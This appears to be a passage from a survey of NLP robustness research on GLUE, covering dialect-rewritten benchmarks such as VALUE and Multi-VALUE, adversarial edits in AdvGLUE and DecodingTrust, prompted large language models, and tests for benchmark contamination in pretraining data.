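The program also replaces words using a list of 1,988 pairs, such as "arguing" and "beefing". Ziems, Chen and colleagues extracted the pairs from Twitter posts and filtered them by hand. They rewrote every GLUE task except MRPC, which is proprietary.

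AAVE speakers from Atlanta's Black community checked the grammar rules, and four of them helped to design the check. They objected to the word "acceptability" because it recalled a history of people calling their speech incorrect, so the question became whether the words and their order "make sense". Three speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted between 91 and 98 per cent of the changes, and all three accepted between 58 per cent (the "it's" rule) and 85 per cent (dropped possessive endings).

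Ziems, Chen and colleagues then built a gold test set by having speakers confirm each rewritten sentence or supply their own version. The speakers supplied their own version for about 31 per cent. A sentence can contain several changes, so rules that are nearly always right individually can still produce many sentences that a speaker would phrase differently.

The next table gives RoBERTa-base's scores, averaged over three runs. The first three columns are for a model trained on standard GLUE, and the last is for a model trained on both versions.

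| Task | Standard English | AAVE, by rule | AAVE, gold | AAVE by rule, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.3 | 55.6 | n/a | 56.5 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 82.0 | 81.1 | n/a | 82.1 |

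The drops in score are small. The largest is on SST-2, at 2.2 points on the sentences rewritten by rule and 2.6 on the gold set. Training on both versions recovered the lost point on AAVE and raised the average on standard English from 82.0 to 82.5.

Ziems, Chen and colleagues also applied one rule at a time to MNLI hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly. Word replacements produced a new error in 5.9 per cent of cases, double negatives in 6.9 per cent and uninflected verbs in 2.9 per cent. With double negatives, the most common error was to call a neutral pair a contradiction. This fits the audits of MNLI, which found that negative words in a hypothesis are a cue for contradiction. A second "no" that adds no meaning in AAVE probably strengthens that cue, so a shortcut learned from MNLI's annotators works against AAVE speakers.

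### Multi-VALUE and other varieties of English

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects and 189 features, taken from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each feature is in each dialect. The program applies an obligatory feature every time, a moderately common one 60 per cent of the time and a rare one 30 per cent of the time.

To check the rules, 72 speakers of ten dialects reviewed about 19,000 sentence pairs. Ziems, Held and colleagues report results for 92 rules, of which 74 were more than 95 per cent accurate and only two were below 85 per cent. Coverage of dialects was uneven, with 29 speakers of Chicano English and 11 of Indian English, but only one of urban African American English and none of Singaporean English.

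They tested models on question answering, translation and turning questions into database queries. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) applied the rules to seven GLUE tasks. They trained RoBERTa-base on standard English using adapters, small modules inserted between a network's layers.

| Test data | CoLA | Average of the other six tasks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 58.3 | 87.7 | 83.5 |
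| Nigerian English | 23.7 | 85.0 | 76.3 |
| African American English | 14.1 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| Indian English | 16.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Singaporean English | −0.4 | 82.8 | 70.9 |

CoLA accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in scores on African American English, but it is a poor test of understanding in another dialect. Its labels record whether a sentence is acceptable in the English that linguists were describing, so a model that rejects "She study linguistics" is applying a rule it learned from its training data. Ziems, Chen and colleagues made no gold version of CoLA because nobody could say how to translate a deliberately ungrammatical sentence. Without CoLA, the falls range from 2.7 points for Nigerian English to 4.9 for Singaporean English.

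Training on rewritten data for each task raises the six-task average on African American English from 84.8 to 87.5, almost the same as on standard English. To avoid new training for every task, Held and colleagues trained one adapter on 1,000 sentence pairs to make the network represent a dialect sentence the same way as its standard version. Over all seven tasks, this added 2.8 points for African American English and 3.9 for Singaporean English, but only 0.3 for Indian and 0.4 for Nigerian English. *DADA* (2023), which combines a separate adapter for each linguistic feature, gained 1.8 points on the African American English version of GLUE with another model, FLAN-T5.

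On the question-answering tests, RoBERTa-base trained on a mixture of all the dialect features gained 2.7 points on average across six varieties but lost 1.2 on standard English.

### Hostile edits and real speakers

AdvGLUE's automatic edits come from a search for wording that fools a model, so its scores matter most when someone, such as a spammer, wants the model to be wrong. They don't measure how often ordinary misspellings cause errors, because the benchmark leaves out every edit that the target systems handled correctly. VALUE applies its dialect rules regardless of how a model answers, so its score drops are closer to what a group of users would experience. On SST-2, RoBERTa-base's error rate rises from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent, which means about 40 per cent more errors for people who write in AAVE.

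VALUE is also an extreme test, because it inserts dialect features as densely as the grammar allows, while real speakers vary them with their audience and setting. Multi-VALUE's gold data for Indian English give an idea of the difference. RoBERTa-base scored 81.8 on standard questions, 76.1 on questions rewritten by rule and 77.7 on the versions that speakers had corrected, so the rules overstated the fall by 1.6 points. On VALUE's gold set, by contrast, scores were usually slightly lower than on the rule-written data.

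Neither benchmark tests new topics or genres, apart from the human-written part of AdvGLUE. The rewritten SST-2 still consists of film reviews, and the rewritten QNLI still pairs questions with Wikipedia sentences. People who write in AAVE or Indian English often write about other topics and in other settings, and Held and colleagues say they are unsure how well their method would work under such changes. The rules also come mostly from linguists' interviews, so they describe speech better than writing, and Multi-VALUE changes grammar but not regional vocabulary.

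### Successors and current models

Newer dialect tests often use language models for the rewriting. In *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed rules depend too much on context to generalise. They had GPT-4o-mini translate 1,000 examples each from SST-2 and four SuperGLUE tasks into AAVE. Ten speakers from New York rated how well the translations reflected AAVE, with averages of 7.0 to 7.3 out of 10. The speakers did not rate VALUE's sentences, and the preference for the new translations over VALUE's came from language models, including GPT-4o-mini itself. Five OpenAI and Google models scored 0.6 to 2.0 points lower on the translated SST-2 examples than on the originals, about the same drop as RoBERTa-base had on VALUE.

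*DialectLLM* (2026) also criticises rule-based rewriting, saying that it often exaggerates dialect features. But researchers still use VALUE. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models without fine-tuning them on the tasks.

| Model | GLUE | VALUE | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 |

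These falls are more than ten times the 0.9-point fall in the original VALUE experiment. Dialect may not explain all of the difference, since VALUE leaves out MRPC and the two averages may cover different tasks. Painter and colleagues then trained the models further on text from 18 varieties of English, followed by ordinary instruction data. Qwen's VALUE score rose to 65.6, Llama's barely changed and Gemma's fell to 43.7.

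AdvGLUE also remains in use, for example in *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety and security tests. Studies of small edits on other benchmarks suggest that models still have this weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower the scores of even the largest models by several points, and that commercial models lose about as much as open ones. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that changes of vocabulary hurt 23 language models more than changes of sentence structure, and that both altered the models' ranking. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o reasoned step by step through 100 school mathematics problems and solved 90 per cent of them, but only 70 per cent after the researchers swapped letters in some of the words.

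In all these tests a good model should give the same answer after the edit. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the opposite case, in which the edit destroys information that a reader needs. They deleted every noun, for instance, or shuffled the words. A model that still answers correctly must be using something other than the meaning. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

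R = 100 × (score after the edit − chance) / (score before the edit − chance)

On MNLI, where chance is 33.3, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8 on the original pairs. Its R was 72, which means it still got about 73 per cent right when the pairs contained no nouns. The table compares MNLI with ANLI, whose writers left fewer cues.

| System | MNLI score | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI score | ANLI, R without nouns |
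|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Grok 4.7, the only system that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task. Every other system kept much more on MNLI than on ANLI.

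One possible reason is that the models had seen MNLI in their training text and recognised the damaged items. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, later than any of the models could have seen. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and style, and others avoided its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. This advantage reversed when the small grammatical words that carry many of the cues were removed instead. The models therefore cope with missing nouns on MNLI mainly because of how its hypotheses were written, and the same cues help a model that has never been fine-tuned on the task.

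## Language models that are prompted and not trained on GLUE

A prompt for a GLUE task describes the task, gives the sentence or sentence pair, and asks for one of the allowed answers. Some prompts also include a few solved examples. The model's weights don't change, so it learns nothing from GLUE's 390,000 MNLI training pairs unless they were in its pretraining data.

All the earlier tests define out-of-distribution data relative to a model's training examples for the task, and a prompted model has none. The nearest equivalent is its pretraining text, which contains billions or trillions of words and which companies often keep secret. Yang and colleagues could calculate a drop in performance for GPT-3.5 in GLUE-X, but the figure only compares its scores on two sets of test data. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which set, if either, was closer to the model's training text.

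### Reading off an answer

One way to score a prompted model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the allowed answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ended each MNLI prompt by asking for one word, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and counted the most probable of the three as the answer. A model scored this way can favour one word whatever the sentences are. When they removed the nouns from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single one of the three answers to 87 per cent of the pairs, compared with 52 per cent when the pairs were intact.

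They corrected for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting each answer's average score over the whole test set before picking the highest. In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one pair and 0.7 for another, and "no" gets 0.1 and 0.3. The uncorrected answer is "yes" both times. The averages are 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so after centring "yes" leads on the first pair (+0.1 against −0.1) and "no" leads on the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22 per cent of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns by uncorrected accuracy, and 49 per cent by centred accuracy. Centring assumes that the test set contains a mixture of labels, and it needs the whole set at once, so it can't be used on a single pair of sentences.

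The other way is to let the model write a reply and then interpret it. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a large evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that on AdvGLUE, the altered GLUE sentences, GPT-3.5 gave a reply that was not one of the options on 2.1 per cent of items, and GPT-4 on 0.2 per cent. In these cases, GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled, and GPT-4 that a review was neutral when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed. Both replies count as errors, although a careful reader might well give either.

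The prompt also affects scores, more for some models than for others. LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, got 68.2 per cent right on BOSS's test of inference about legal contracts when the prompt contained only instructions, and 19.3 per cent when it also contained solved examples from MNLI. A drop that large probably means that the model switched to favouring a different label. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were steadier, and *DecodingTrust* found that neither more detailed task descriptions nor a warning about adversarial text significantly changed their results on AdvGLUE.

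### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested the chatbot a few months after its release. OpenAI did not yet offer a way to query it automatically, so they used AdvGLUE's small public development set, which has 576 examples across five tasks. The "attack success rate" they report is the share of wrong answers, since random guessing scores 50 per cent on two-label tasks. The table shows accuracy instead, with the two halves of MNLI averaged and the five tasks weighted equally.

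| Model | Test data | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | AdvGLUE | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE | 62.6 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 67.0 | 81.9 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++ | 64.9 | 24.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++ | 77.2 | 23.1 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 54.0 |

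The lower four rows come from *DecodingTrust*. All three models did better on AdvGLUE than DeBERTa-large, which scored 60.9 after fine-tuning on GLUE. But AdvGLUE's automatic edits had fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so the set is harder for models of that kind. GPT-4 scored only 9 points lower on AdvGLUE than on the unedited sentences.

*DecodingTrust* therefore aimed new edits at models more like GPT. It applied AdvGLUE's five word-level attack programs to GLUE's validation sentences, but changed the programs' goal to lowering the probability of the right answer given a prompt. The programs targeted three openly available chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. *DecodingTrust* then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the edited sentences, called AdvGLUE++. The table shows results for the edits aimed at Alpaca, which lowered scores the most. GPT-4's score fell from 80.0 to 54.0.

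Part of that fall may come from wrong labels. When people checked the output of such programs for AdvGLUE, they rejected more than half of the edits they saw. The QQP scores suggest a similar problem in AdvGLUE++. GPT-4 got 92 per cent right on AdvGLUE's question pairs, which people had checked, but 23 per cent on those in AdvGLUE++, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Either the edits consistently misled it, or many of them changed whether two questions ask the same thing, as replacing one word easily can. Some failures are clear, however, such as when GPT-4 changed its verdict on a review after "experienced" became "skilled".

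Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on out-of-distribution text. They ruled out GLUE-X because ChatGPT's training data might include the whole of GLUE, and chose two datasets released in 2022, after the period its training text was known to cover. The first was Flipkart's product reviews, which GLUE-X also uses. The second was DDXPlus, where the task is to diagnose a patient from a dialogue with a doctor, with 50 possible diseases. On Flipkart, ChatGPT had an F1 of 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-large, a network about 400 times smaller that had been trained on inference and not on reviews. On DDXPlus, ChatGPT had 20.2 and the related model text-davinci-003 had 19.6, a difference too small to be meaningful on 100 cases.

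The Flipkart scores are hard to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues list two classes for the data but give random guessing an F1 of 20, which is too low for a two-class task. Two of the other models, GPT-J and BLOOM, have the same scores as each other on Flipkart and all six adversarial sets, so both probably gave one fixed answer per task.

### Prompted models against small fine-tuned ones in BOSS

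BOSS allows a more direct comparison because prompted and fine-tuned models were run on the same data. The table gives scores on the two training sources, Amazon and MNLI, and the average over each task's three outside datasets. "With examples" means the prompt included solved examples from the training source.

| Model | Amazon | Outside sentiment | MNLI | Outside inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
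| T5-base, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 57.5 | 89.4 | 45.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 58.7 | 90.6 | 51.9 |
| text-davinci-003, instructions only | 82.9 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 46.0 |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 84.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 85.6 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 87.8 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |

Fine-tuned models scored higher on the training sources, but prompted models scored higher on sentiment data from other sources, by 12.7 points or more. Part of the reason may be the neutral label, which stands for three stars in the Amazon data. A prompted model uses only the ordinary meaning of "neutral", which lowers its score on Amazon and helps it elsewhere.

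The advantage is much smaller for natural language inference. On WANLI, whose machine-written pairs imitate MNLI, fine-tuned T5-base beat both OpenAI models by at least ten points. Fine-tuning a larger network helped about as much as prompting, since T5-3B came within 1.3 points of the best prompted result.

The BOSS paper concludes that fine-tuning is the better choice when there is plenty of in-distribution training data, and prompting is better when there is not. It also says that nobody could tell which of the BOSS datasets were new to the prompted models.

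### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most recent scores are from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in November 2026. They compared eight language models, given only instructions and no fine-tuning, with RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on each task. They used GLUE's public validation sets.

| Model | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 |
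| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 |

Every prompted model beat RoBERTa-base on RTE, by 9 to 20 points, but only three beat it on MNLI, by at most 1.5 points. This is probably because RTE has a small training set, while MNLI has enough examples for RoBERTa-base to learn how the annotators used the three labels. Larger encoders close much of the gap on RTE. For example, ELECTRA-large scored 88.5 in the GLUE-X experiments. RTE's validation set is also small, so a score of 90 has a standard error of 1.8 points.

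All eight models got between 93 and 100 per cent right on the new pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made from recent Wikipedia text, so the low MNLI scores do not mean that models like Grok 4.7 are poor at inference. The new pairs are easier, partly because of how they were chosen. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, 14 volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and a pair was kept only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged it. This removed disputed pairs of the kind found in MNLI. Muse Glimmer's 67.2 on MNLI is instead due to a strong bias towards one answer.

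None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the only OpenAI model in the table, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The scores therefore don't indicate how well the newest models would do on GLUE's tasks.

Prompted models do worse in some smaller languages. *ltzGLUE* (2026) presents a GLUE-style benchmark for Luxembourgish, on which fine-tuned encoders beat prompted language models at tasks with complex structure. The prompted models performed comparably on only a few tasks, mainly topic classification and entailment, and their outputs varied substantially between runs and prompt wordings.

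Researchers now use GLUE itself mainly to compare small models that they train themselves. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) uses all nine tasks to compare training methods on the smallest GPT-2. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) fine-tunes BERT on every task except WNLI, and cites limited computing resources as the reason for not using larger models. The exception is work that turns a text generator into an encoder. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) does this with Google's Gemma, then fine-tunes the resulting model on each GLUE task in the traditional way.

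### How much of GLUE is in pretraining text

Researchers usually test prompted models on GLUE's validation data, whose labels have been public since 2018, so keeping the labels of four test sets private does little to protect these models' scores.

Pretraining data may contain the text of a test item alone or together with its label. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the first, milder form of contamination. They searched C4, the dataset Google used to train T5, for the inputs of GLUE's test sets, and counted only exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. C4 contains 156 billion words and punctuation marks from an April 2019 copy of the web.

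| Task | First text found in C4 (%) | Second text found in C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 14.4 | n/a |
| SST-2 | 11.0 | n/a |
| MRPC | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| STS-B | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| MNLI (premise, hypothesis) | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| QNLI (question, sentence) | 1.8 | 53.6 |
| RTE | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| WNLI | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Most of this overlap is probably ordinary text that appears both in GLUE and elsewhere on the web. QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, but annotators wrote its questions, which hardly appear in C4. Short sentences also match by chance. Dodge and colleagues found no sign that C4 contained uploaded copies of the datasets with labels, so a model trained on it could recognise some test sentences but would have no answers to copy. They still advised care with zero-shot and few-shot tests, because even unlabelled exposure could make the results misleading.

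Later text collections contain more benchmark data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) covers ten large corpora and reports that RTE and the Winograd puzzles, among other benchmarks, appear in collections such as RedPajama. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), RedPajama contains 58.2 per cent of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, and another corpus, The Pile, contains about 30 per cent. All of WNLI except its test pairs is built on those puzzles.

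### Tests for memorised items

For models whose training text is secret, researchers have to look for signs of memory in the output. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Pick ten random items from one part of a dataset, such as WNLI's validation set.
2. Give the model the name of the dataset and of the part, the first sentence and the label, and ask it to finish the second sentence exactly as in the dataset.
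3. Repeat the request without naming the dataset.
4. Compare both completions with the real sentence.

If including the dataset's name in the prompt makes the completions much closer to the original, the model has probably seen the data. In a second version of the test, GPT-4 judges the completions, and one exact copy or two near-exact copies among ten completions count as contamination. This version agreed with human experts in 27 of 28 cases. Golchin and Surdeanu also deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on part of RTE's training set, and the method detected it.

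GPT-4 showed signs of contamination with both the training and validation sets of WNLI. Naming the dataset in the prompt raised the overlap with the real validation sentences from 0.36 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 also reproduced training items, but not validation items, from RTE. For IMDB, one of GLUE-X's out-of-distribution datasets, it reproduced reviews only from the training half. GPT-3.5 showed no signs of contamination with any of these datasets.

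Golchin and Surdeanu's WNLI result shows that GPT-4 had learned the dataset's format, but it is much less certain that GPT-4 had memorised the answers. In one of their examples, labelled "entailment", a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the top. GPT-4 completed the hypothesis exactly, writing that the cat waited at the top. But WNLI's hypotheses repeat part of the premise with the pronoun filled in, so a model that has learned this format can work out what "it" refers to and write the correct hypothesis without having seen the item.

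The method can also miss contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model does not always memorise contaminated items word for word, so it may fail to complete an item that was in its training data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had another false alarm when they hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On the sentence-pair tasks, the model was right 43 to 70 per cent of the time, but much of that was copying, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred once in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 per cent, and the model restored words from ANLI about as often as words from MNLI.

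They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo 3 models they tested, for matching 13-word sequences. They found matches for 21 per cent of MNLI's premises and about 71 per cent of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but for only 1 to 4 per cent of the longer hypotheses. The training data thus contained much of the source text but few of the items themselves.

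### Whether contamination raises scores

If memory helped with damaged sentences, models should handle the damage better when the premise is in their pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 80 comparisons across four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Seven showed a difference beyond sampling error, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence that memory does not explain why models can label MNLI pairs without nouns. It does not rule out that exposure raises scores on intact items, and too few hypotheses turned up in the pretraining data to test their effect.

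Other evidence is mixed. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that models do not always do better on the contaminated part of a dataset or worse on the clean part. *WinoWhat* cites earlier work in which accuracy on Winograd puzzles fell significantly once researchers had minimised the overlap with training data. These puzzles come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, so knowing one may help a lot with the other.

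Contamination also affects the rewritten test sets. A model that has memorised a GLUE validation sentence and its label could correctly label the edited version in AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++ from memory, which would look like robustness.

### What counts as out-of-distribution for a pretrained model

Flipkart's reviews are out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on film reviews, but a language model trained on millions of web pages about shopping has probably seen similar text. Researchers have dealt with this by choosing different reference points.

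The strictest approach counts the pretraining text as training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a pretrained model's drop in performance may reflect the distance between the test data and everything it has read, including the pretraining text. It notes that training a model from scratch would settle what is new to it, but that this is very expensive for large models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this on a small scale, training a small network from scratch, letter by letter, on children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so stories with typos are certain to be out-of-distribution. The setup is less realistic, though, because all large models have seen typos in training.

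A more practical choice is text from after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose their two datasets, Flipkart and DDXPlus, for this reason, and BOSS's creators say that a shift in time is the only one that can be confirmed for large language models. A model cannot have memorised answers from new text, but the text may still resemble its training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, since product reviews and medical questions were common on the web long before 2022, and they suggest calling such data "out-of-example". *LUNA* (2023) also warns that the next generation of models may train on the new data, which would make it unsuitable for testing them. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) still used Flipkart and DDXPlus to test two later models, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral,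 and assumed that both datasets were out-of-distribution.

*DecodingTrust* instead uses text in rare styles. A paraphrasing program rewrote the 872 sentences of SST-2's validation set as tweets, Shakespeare, Bible verses and Romantic poetry. The researchers assumed that all of these styles except tweets are scarce on the modern web. The table gives accuracy with no examples in the prompt, with eight in SST-2's original style, and with eight in the style of the test sentences.

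| Style of test sentences | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, original style | GPT-3.5, same style | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, original style | GPT-4, same style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 90.7 | n/a | 94.4 | 95.9 | n/a |
| Tweets | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Shakespeare | 64.6 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Bible | 63.1 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
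| Poetry | 69.3 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Some of the loss may come from the paraphrasing. The program had a cautious setting and a freer one, and the table uses the freer one. GPT-3.5 scored 80.1 on the Shakespearean sentences with the cautious setting and 64.6 with the freer one, which produces more Shakespearean sentences but is also more likely to lose the reviewer's opinion. *aiXamine* reuses the test with a set of 9,592 sentences, exactly eleven times the 872 in SST-2's development set. *DecodingTrust* reports ten rewritten versions plus the original, so about 9 per cent of *aiXamine*'s out-of-distribution set is probably plain SST-2.

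The last columns for each model show the effect of a shift between the examples in the prompt and the test items, similar to the shift between training and test data in GLUE-X. When the examples matched the test items, GPT-3.5 gained more than six points in the three unusual styles and GPT-4 gained about one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) also reports that larger models were less affected by such a shift. When the examples came from SST-2 and the test items from Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, or the other way round, the small models' accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, while the largest still got over 90 per cent right. Each score is based on only 100 test items. In BOSS, however, matching examples did not help with sentiment. The SemEval score of text-davinci-003 was 68.9 with examples from Amazon and 65.1 with examples from SemEval.

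Distribution shift can also come from a new task instead of new text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and gave it examples of others in the prompt. It struggled to learn the new functions and tended to apply whichever function from its training best fitted the examples. GLUE cannot test for this, because the training data of large models certainly includes sentiment and paraphrase tasks.

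A fine-tuned large language model has a training set again, so the old definition of out-of-distribution applies. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a task and tested it on other datasets for the same task. The baseline was the original Llama-2, so any data seen in pretraining would help both models. On the other datasets, the fine-tuned models were consistently better at paraphrase and inference, but the best of them only matched the original on sentiment. They were worse than the original on tasks that require writing text, such as summarization. The study suggests that classification transfers better because the possible answers are few and stay the same across datasets.
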